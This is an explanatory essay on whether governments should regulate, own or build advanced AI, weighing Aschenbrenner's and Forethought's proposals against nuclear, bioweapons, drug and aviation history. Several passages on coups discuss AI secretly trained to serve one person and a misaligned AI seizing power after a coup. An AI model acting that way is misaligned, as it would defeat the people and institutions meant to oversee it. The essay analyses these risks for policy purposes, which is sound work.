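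A law can have this effect without naming anyone, if honest companies follow it and others evade it. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as small updates to avoid another round of certification, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. To prevent this, a rule has to cover models that companies use only internally, and the state has to be able to catch companies that cheat. Winter and Bullock recommend protecting whistleblowers, which would help because employees know whether a model is really new. It would be evidence of this effect if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew more at the companies with the best safety records than at the others.

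The last danger is that AI work moves abroad. In a story illustrating this, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues in China. Within four years the world is in the same position as before, except that the leading projects are in countries that care less about safety. The safety research done in America turns out to be useless because the systems there were too weak. Cochrane similarly says that America can slow AI down at home but not in China.

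*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out a stronger version of this argument and then rejects it. In this version, countries that lead in AI gain advantages that grow over time, while safety discoveries spread freely, so a country that slows down seems to lose its lead without making anyone safer. One reply is that countries that regulate early gain influence over other countries' rules. A more basic reply is that the argument underestimates the danger, because a country gains nothing by winning the race if nobody can control the system it builds.

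How much a single country can achieve depends on its lead over rivals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that rivals can match the most advanced AI within months, so restrictions on its spread can delay them by only a few months. A rule that applies to every company that sells in a country gives developers less reason to move than one that applies only to companies based there. Stopping a foreign military project would require an agreement between states. After a rule passes, the warning signs would be researchers and data centres leaving and AI progress speeding up abroad. The second sign matters more, because a researcher who moves to a country with similar rules does not increase the risk.

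### Whether to wait for experience

In *Cochrane's Law*, Sooran sums up Cochrane's position as the rule that governments should not regulate a new technology until they have enough experience to understand its full impact. Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a major invention, and that governments usually deal with dangers as they appear. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a modern airliner without ending air travel. He also thinks that pre-approval of chatbots would lead to censorship, because officials would begin by checking a model's answers about a disputed election.

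Pre-approval limited to a short list of physical dangers, such as help with making weapons, would reduce the risk of censorship. The argument that rules should wait for experience is harder to answer for most harms. Good rules about AI fraud are much easier to write after some has occurred, and people survive the mistakes made along the way. People who fear extinction deny Cochrane's claim that there "has always been time to learn". A society can learn from a disaster such as a plane crash because most of its people survive, which would not be true of extinction.

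Cochrane also asks where the market failure is. He was answering a statement by economists and others that focused on job losses, and it is a good question to ask about job losses. For catastrophic risk, Kolt and the anonymous expert have given an answer, and it conflicts with Cochrane's preferred remedy. He says in the essay's conclusion, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that societies will adapt to AI as they always have, through competition. But someone who thinks that companies cut corners because they are racing would see more competition as the problem.

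Broughel takes extinction more seriously. He contrasts prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and on a society rich enough to cope with whatever happens. He lists eight scenarios that differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how dangerous it is, and whether any policy can deal with it at a bearable cost. He judges resilience the best approach in four of them and thinks either approach could be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

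That conclusion doesn't follow from counting scenarios. Resilience wins in the four where such AI is impossible, where it is harmless, or where no policy can achieve what its supporters want, and prevention loses in these almost by definition. The count would matter only if all eight scenarios were equally likely and equally important. Broughel himself accepts the strictest controls when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and his example is software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. So his disagreement with advocates of regulation is largely about how likely the catastrophe is and how much evidence they must provide before governments act.

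### Regulation compared with what

A flawed regulator can still be better than none. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without regulation and would be 4% under ideal rules. If real officials would bring it down to 7%, government failure loses half of the possible benefit, but regulation still makes people safer. To show that regulation increases the risk, critics have to argue that real rules would raise it above 10%.

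Economists who are sceptical of government use the same reasoning against careless talk of market failure. A Cato Institute article on such arguments says that it is far better to compare an intervention with realistic alternatives than to compare markets with an unattainable ideal. Tabarrok applies this principle when he says that the faults of AI companies are not enough to justify government involvement, but it also implies that the faults of governments are not enough to rule it out. A reader of *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* asked, "Did you actually mention a downside vs. no regulation?" Another reader responded to the 737 MAX example by arguing that Boeing's influence over its regulator was a real failure, but that heavy regulation has still made air travel extremely safe.

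Alternatives to regulation can also depend on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, and their version of resilience is more active than Broughel's. They want better defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that society can withstand misuse from any source. But they admit that this requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and that the federal government is not known for doing such things well. Government incompetence, if it is an argument against licensing, is therefore also an argument against resilience. Their proposals also mainly address misuse, and it is less clear how better defences at a hospital would help against a misaligned system more capable than the hospital's defenders.

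Broughel recommends risk-risk analysis, in which officials compare the risks a policy would reduce with the risks it would increase. Nobody has reliable numbers for AI, but some policies are more likely than others to backfire in the four ways described. Requiring companies to publish what their systems can do takes up little of a safety team's time, hardly slows anyone down, and gives companies little reason to leave the country, though it may reveal useful secrets to rivals. Under a licensing system, officials can get much more wrong, and companies have much more to gain from capturing the regulator. A ban in one country is simple and hard to capture, but it is the policy most likely to send the work abroad.

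## Arguments about the state as owner or builder of AI

Some people who fear AI want the state to go beyond regulating AI companies and either own them or build the most advanced AI itself. Owning a company is different from directing its work, since a government can hold half of the shares and leave the research alone, or direct the research without owning any shares.

### Ownership for money and ownership for safety

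Much of the 2026 debate about public ownership has been about money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Senator Sanders's bill to take half of the big AI companies' stock through a one-time tax paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends, and give the public votes and board seats. Three days after Sanders announced the bill, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies too.

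State ownership of shares in AI companies would not necessarily make AI safer. Schneier objects that it entangles corporate profit with the public interest. A government that pays its voters dividends from AI loses money when it delays a product, so it may become a more lenient regulator. The government's board members could insist on caution, but only if they put safety ahead of the dividend.

Fear of catastrophe plays a larger part in other proposals. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to seize AI companies without compensation. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government emergency powers over industry. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman can't tell whether the companies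 are building something that will cause human extinction or exaggerating the danger to attract investors, but he wants to seize them either way.

Schneier and Sanders would have the government wait until investors abandon AI companies, then turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories, run their data centres like public utilities, and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. The government would also drop the goal of AGI, which would probably reduce the risk of misalignment more than the other changes, provided that other developers dropped the goal too.

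David Sacks called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He expects nationalisation to speed up the merging of companies and government, which could give America a Chinese-style social credit system. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes. He predicts that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would compete to please officials. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) would prefer the state to act as a referee.

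Some supporters of public ownership share part of this worry. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI even after the state takes it over.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The safety case for state control depends more on who directs the research than on who owns the shares. Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

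Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for a government AI project in June 2024, in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. Democracies don't let private citizens command nuclear weapons, and he thinks they shouldn't let the head of a company command superintelligence either. He argues that a company head with that power might be able to overthrow the US government without the help of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them.

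Aschenbrenner also argues that the state could better prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, whereas the state can vet and monitor researchers and guard data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, says that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, a company's own caution doesn't protect people from what a thief might do with its models.

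A single project would also have more freedom to pause. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it delays training for three months to investigate a worrying test result, it loses its lead to that rival. A single American project could take the same three months and still be six months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. Schneier and Sanders, however, say Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leading companies, which would leave little time for a pause.

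Aschenbrenner considers regulation too slow for a period when AI might change every week. He imagines officials who get ambiguous safety results and must decide whether to delay the next model by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights of the current one. That choice would still be hard in a government project, because the theft would give officials a strong reason not to delay. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that they would cope well, but his main point is that startups would do worse.

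Another argument for having few developers is that each one adds a chance for something to go wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 4% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. A single project could be four times as dangerous as each of the five and still be slightly safer than all of them together. The real difference is probably smaller, because companies train their systems in similar ways and may make the same mistake.

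Aschenbrenner's project need not involve literal nationalisation. The AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. They could later sell civilian products. Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

He presents all this mainly as a prediction, and expects a project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. If he is right that one is inevitable, it makes sense to prepare early. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this, pointing out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments still buy all three as customers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, expects the United States to move from mandatory reporting to conditions on releases, and then to secure facilities and priority access for the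 state. It expects the companies to stay in private hands unless a crisis leads the government to reconsider.

### A project run by many states

Kokotajlo's United Nations project would put training runs to a vote, which is meant to create the power to stop them without giving it to a single government. In his comment on Tabarrok's essay, he also wants a diverse group of countries to see what happens in the project and to have their own experts debate the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough.

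If the voting rule let any country veto a training run, the project would be hard to rush, but a country that wanted to go faster would have a reason to leave and build AI alone. Under majority rule, some countries could approve a run that others thought might kill everyone. Letting many countries watch the work would also make the model's weights harder to protect, since any of their experts could be a spy.

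Aschenbrenner wants a narrower alliance of democracies, partly because allies could check each other. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of AI with other countries and promise not to attack them with superintelligence. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The alliance would be easier to set up than a project of all the major powers, but China would have to trust a promise from its rivals.

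*An international project to develop AGI* tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The paper is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, which describes the series as work in progress that it mostly does not plan to continue.

### How one project would change the race

Forethought is more sceptical of a project run by one country or a Western alliance. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the likely effects of one such project with those of several competing ones.

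Merging Western AI companies into a single project would stop them racing each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also slow the race between companies, so a merger might add little. Competition can improve safety, because it gives companies a motive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would remove these incentives.

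Combining all Western computing power in one government project might lengthen the American lead over China and give the project more time to pause, but bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might shorten the lead. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. If the merger added four months to a six-month lead and China's response took away five, the United States would have a five-month lead and a more determined rival. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead.

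China's response is the weakest point in the case for a national project. The Cairo Review argues that the more Americans describe AI as a source of catastrophic weapons, the more reason China has to see American companies as part of a military project. Both governments then bring their AI companies closer to the state. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to predict.

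Forethought also questions how much a merger would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but it also expects China to try harder to steal them. A merger would therefore do more to keep AI away from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

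### Power without rivals

Forethought guesses that a single Western project would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate too much power, but calls this very uncertain. The project would have more resources than any one company, and no rival would have the expertise to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. With only one project to deal with, the government would probably become much more closely involved in it.

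The most serious danger is a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize control of the state. A would-be dictator has always needed many people to obey, and Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that make government control acceptable. If AI systems did the generals' work and obeyed every order, that check would disappear. Aschenbrenner warns that company heads could seize power without their employees' help, but the same argument applies to a president.

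A single project would make such a coup easier because its leaders could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could also secretly train it to serve one person while appearing to serve the government. Forethought thinks outsiders would be less likely to discover this if no other company had the skill to look for it.

A coup could also lead to misaligned AI taking over. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, since they can't easily use other humans to control it during the coup. They might overthrow the government and then lose power to the AI.

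Forethought proposes several safeguards for a single project:

- The project could do only the main training and safety tests, and then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.
- Laws could forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies.
- Outsiders could see what its systems can do and how it assesses their risks.
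- Its developers could follow strict procedures to prevent secret loyalties.

These measures would help, but a government that controlled the project could cancel them. A company that stops selling its best models loses customers to rivals, but a state monopoly has no rivals to lose them to and would only be breaking a rule. Forethought has not found a convincing answer to the question of what would make such a project respect its limits once it became enormously powerful.

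Leaving AI to private companies does not solve the problem either. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading company could gain unprecedented power. Countries will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, so they may come to depend on whoever makes the best systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now within a few months of each other, which limits what any of them can do alone. That could change if AI began to improve itself quickly and one company got far ahead.

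Forethought proposes that the government deal with this by supervising the leader and making it sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader would also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. This requires a government that is strong enough to enforce these rules but does not control the AI itself.

### A pause that exempts the state

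A government could also monopolize advanced AI without founding a project, by stopping everyone else while it kept building military AI, as Tabarrok expects states to do. In a comment on his essay, Rudi C predicted a selective pause in which "centralized powers will continue ahead", even if their inefficiency slowed them down. Rudi C expected secret development of AGI to lead almost certainly to totalitarianism.

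Kokotajlo replied that most supporters of a pause want it to bind the leading companies. This answers only part of the objection, because a pause could bind every company and still exempt the army. The state's lead over everyone else would then grow each month. This would resemble a national project, but perhaps without public debate, Senate confirmation or an obligation to share anything.

Another commenter argued that anyone who fears bad government work on AI should want a law against it. That principle is right, but the government would have to enforce the law against itself. Supporters of a pause could ask for one that explicitly covers military and intelligence agencies and gives courts or legislators access to their data centres. Foreign inspectors would be a stronger check, since other states have a strong incentive to report cheating. A pause under a treaty is therefore less likely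 to exempt the state than a pause by a single government, though it is much harder to achieve.

### Tyranny and extinction

Before predicting a selective pause, Rudi C said that human extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under it and whose parents certainly did, answered that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly to allow more time to prevent it. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he supports some kinds of AI regulation partly because he thinks they reduce the risk of it.

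The ranking of tyranny and extinction can decide whether a policy is worthwhile. Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Let *t* be the value of permanent tyranny, which is negative for anyone who thinks it worse than extinction. If *E* is the chance of extinction and *T* the chance of permanent tyranny, then:

expected value = 1 − *E* − (1 − *t*) × *T*

Suppose a government project would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 13%. The table gives the gain and the loss in hundredths of a good future.

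| View of permanent tyranny | *t* | Gain from lower extinction risk | Loss from higher tyranny risk | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a good future | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| As bad as extinction | 0 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Much worse than extinction | −1 | 10 | 16 | No |

The answer changes at *t* = −0.25. Someone who considers tyranny only slightly worse than extinction should still support the project, so Rudi C's ranking alone does not settle the matter. The answer also depends on how much worse tyranny is and how much the project changes each risk.

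If Wei Dai and Kokotajlo are right, though, the ranking doesn't matter for the policies they support, because a policy that reduced both risks would be worthwhile at any value of *t* below 1. They therefore disagree with Rudi C mostly about the effects of policies, which may differ from one policy to another. Publishing what companies' systems can do makes a secret seizure of power harder, while giving one government all the advanced AI makes it easier.

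It is also uncertain how long a tyranny would last. Another commenter, RussellThor, described a belief that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020, and argued that AI on every phone would make organised protest impossible. Wei Dai called the claim about the Soviet Union pure speculation, because China still relies on markets and nobody is attempting an ambitious planned economy with modern computers. AI seems more likely to keep a dictatorship in power through better surveillance than through better economic planning. If tyrannies still eventually collapsed, they would be much less bad than extinction, which would strengthen the case for accepting some risk of tyranny.

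### Four arrangements compared

The same arrangement can reduce one danger and increase another.

| Arrangement | Racing | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms with light rules | Intense at home and abroad | Thieves can target several poorly protected firms | Little time for safety, but rivals may expose faults | Spread among firms, unless one gets far ahead |
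| Regulated firms | Weaker at home if the rules bind every leading firm | The state can require better security | Depends on how good the rules are | Spread among firms and the state |
| One national project | None between domestic firms, perhaps more between states | Harder for criminals, easier for the government itself | More freedom to pause, but no rival to notice a mistake | Highest |
| International project | Lowest if all the major powers join | Harder for any one government, but many possible spies | Members can vote to stop | One project, but many states share control |

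In theory, an international project would do the most to reduce racing and would give its members real power to stop development. It would also be the hardest to create, and it would lose much of its advantage if a major power stayed out. A national project would be easier to create, but its benefits depend on the government pausing when it has the lead and respecting limits that it could remove.

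For people who think the risk of misalignment is fairly low, regulated firms look like the best of the four arrangements. Forethought's researchers put that risk below 10%, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could outweigh their worry about concentrated power. Someone who puts it at 80% and thinks companies will race regardless of the rules has much more reason to accept a single project. Even then, Forethought expects a larger difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between one project and several. Both a well-run single project and well-regulated companies require a competent government.

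## What states did with earlier dangerous technologies

Governments have managed some dangerous technologies well and others very badly, depending partly on whether they were regulating, using or building them. Tabarrok expects states to restrict private AI while they keep developing military AI. Something similar happened with nuclear technology, where governments made tens of thousands of warheads while rules and public fear slowed the building of power stations.

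### Nuclear weapons

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) explains that the designers expected only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb to add to the explosion, but the other kind reacted too. He also notes that physicists had calculated in 1946 that a hydrogen bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. They were right, but everyone's safety depended on the kind of calculation that went wrong eight years later.

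The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes the aftermath of the test. Fallout made nearby islanders gravely ill, and evacuating them took two days. It also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not on the basis of health risks. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, when the limit for the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff was 3.9. The government blamed a change in the wind, but a later official study found that the explosion itself had dumped the fallout nearby. The Commission had strong reason to play down the accident because it both made the bombs and was responsible for the safety of the tests.

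Public anger over the Bravo test helped start a campaign to halt nuclear testing. Within two months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use the time to catch up and then break the agreement. Opponents of an AI pause now make much the same argument about China. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued testing underground.

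Arms control later achieved more. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Treaties were only part of the cause, since most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War gave both sides less reason to keep the weapons.

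Treaties can still restrain states that distrust each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, but American officials found no large-scale breach, only a possible small excess during 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit for the first time since 1972. When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in November, they promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

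The number of warheads available for use is rising again. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* says the total is falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling retired ones. Nielsen estimates that the remaining weapons could destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. Arms control reduced the danger, but the worst outcome is still possible.

### Keeping the bomb from spreading

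States have had more success at stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to let international inspectors check their nuclear sites. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first nuclear test.

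The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how much difference membership makes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports their finding that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year is 1.14% for a member and 6.65% for a non-member. If those chances stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of pursuing them at some point would be:

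member: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)²⁰ ≈ 20%

non-member: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)²⁰ ≈ 75%

The treaty may not have caused the whole gap, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members and accounting for how likely each country was to ratify. They could not correct for ambitions that governments kept secret, though such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Of 13 earlier studies that looked for a link between the treaty and less proliferation, six found one and seven found mixed results or no link.

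Inspectors have also missed secret nuclear activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for a bomb. Inspectors then gained stronger powers to look for hidden sites, but they still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspection seems to have made cheating harder and riskier, but not impossible.

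### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A state can dismantle a hazard it built, as the United States did when it gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and then destroyed its stockpiles. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Milton Leitenberg, 2014), testimony submitted to Congress, describes 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Some were standby factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

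The convention came into force in 1975, and the programme broke it from that day on. Britain's draft had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out. Unlike the NPT, the convention therefore had no inspections, which probably made cheating much easier, since a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

In 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged air filter and did not replace it. The plant ran for several hours and released a plume of spores. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports at least 66 deaths, with human cases up to 4 kilometres away. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin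 outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

Western governments got detailed information about the programme only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to him. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, promised to abolish the programme but left the same officials in charge. If AI is similar, a law that formally binds the military may do little to stop its secret projects, because even the head of government may not control them.

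Private groups have used anthrax as a weapon too. The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to spread it in Japan in 1993, and letters containing spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. The accidental leak at Sverdlovsk killed far more people than either attack.

### Civil nuclear power

Most Western states mainly regulated nuclear power, and their rules made reactors safer. American reactors have containment buildings designed to hold in radiation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, its containment held in most of the radiation, and studies have found no clear rise in deaths nearby. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no such building. The Soviet state had designed, built and run it, and no independent regulator could overrule the ministries in charge.

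A private operator with a weak regulator can also fail. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. Regulatory capture made this disaster more likely, and Ngo feared it might do the same with AI.

Safety rules also raised costs, though it is hard to say by how much. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Regulation was only part of the problem, because builders also started work before the design was complete, and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt halfway through.

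Fear of accidents slowed construction as well. After Chernobyl, public approval of nuclear power fell sharply and in many places never recovered, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of the country's existing plants. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an economics working paper, finds that growth in the number of plants slowed worldwide, mainly because construction delays increased in democracies. Those delays kept older, less safe plants running longer, which can increase the risk of another accident.

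The benefits lost were probably large, because countries burned coal and gas instead. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimate that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013) gives their estimate of the deaths nuclear power caused as 4,900, which is about one for every 375 prevented.

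Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a much bolder estimate of the harm from slower construction. Economists calculate that without Chernobyl the world would have had 389 more nuclear plants, each saving more than 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution. From these figures, they put the loss in democracies at more than 318 million years of life. They assume that construction would have continued at its earlier pace, which is doubtful for the United States, where 141 million of those years were lost by their estimate, because American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors in 1978. But even a tenth of the estimated loss would far exceed the direct harm from nuclear accidents.

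Civil nuclear power is the best historical support for Tabarrok's worry. The public was afraid of it, and governments that kept their own nuclear warheads made power plants slower and more expensive to build. More people probably died as a result.

### Two kinds of error in drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. Officials usually fear the first error more because of omission bias.

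The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) earned much of its reputation by avoiding the first error. Around 1960, its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere were giving to pregnant women. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States.

The FDA did make the first error with the painkiller Vioxx, which it approved in 1999. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

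A change in American law made it possible to estimate the second error. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also added up the harm from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, this harm came to about 56,000 years of life, at most two-fifths of the years saved.

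The law shortened the wait mostly by paying for more staff. Companies still had to run trials, so the faster approvals don't show that the FDA should approve drugs without evidence. An underfunded regulator can delay good products without catching more of the bad ones, and a government that licensed AI models with a small office would risk the same problem.

How cautious a regulator should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a bad drug does as much harm as a good one does good, it makes sense to approve any drug that is more likely to be good than bad. If a bad drug would do 99 times as much harm, the regulator should be at least 99% sure the drug is good before approving it. Most drugs are fairly close to the first case, because a company can withdraw a bad one before it kills more than a small fraction of the population. In a catastrophe caused by AI, the harm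 would be far more than 99 times the benefit of a good system.

### Airliners and the 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has grown and become much safer under strict regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which makes flying about 39 times safer. Over roughly the same period, annual passengers rose from a few hundred million to more than four billion.

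Regulation was only one reason flying became safer. Airlines had their own reason to prevent crashes, since they lose customers after one, and engines and navigation also improved. But regulators required airlines to adopt what investigators learned from each crash, including crashes of competitors' planes. Competition alone would probably have spread these lessons more slowly.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how oversight can fail even in this system. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its staff had deceived the agency about the software. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more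 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

China grounded the plane the next day, and most other countries followed before the United States did. Because there were several regulators, one that had become too close to a company did less damage. Even with both crashes, the years 2018 to 2022 were the safest on record.

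### How the choice of cases affects the result

The cases differ in the state's main role and in what happened to the worst outcome and the benefits.

| Technology | Main role of the state | Worst outcome | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Builder and user | No nuclear war since 1945, but still possible | Deterrence, if it works |
| Soviet biological weapons | Builder | No known use in war, but a deadly leak | None for the public |
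| Nuclear power | Regulator in most of the West, builder in the Soviet Union | Rare but serious accidents | Large, and partly lost |
| Drugs | Regulator | Some disasters, with others prevented | Large, but delayed |
| Airliners | Regulator | Very few deaths | Almost all kept |

Comparing states' records as builders and as regulators is unfair, because states build weapons, which are meant to be destructive, and this makes them look much more dangerous as builders. A comparison of the two roles within one technology would be better. The Soviet state built Chernobyl, but the French state owns the company that runs France's reactors, and none of those has had an accident close to that scale. It may matter more whether someone independent can stop the builder than whether the builder is the state.

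The cases are also famous ones, which could bias the selection in either direction. Secrecy hides some failures by states. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state bioweapons programme since the convention took effect, but says there were almost certainly others. On the other hand, a list of what governments did leaves out the harm from what they failed to do. Nielsen points to asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments did little to regulate them at first, and millions of people suffered.

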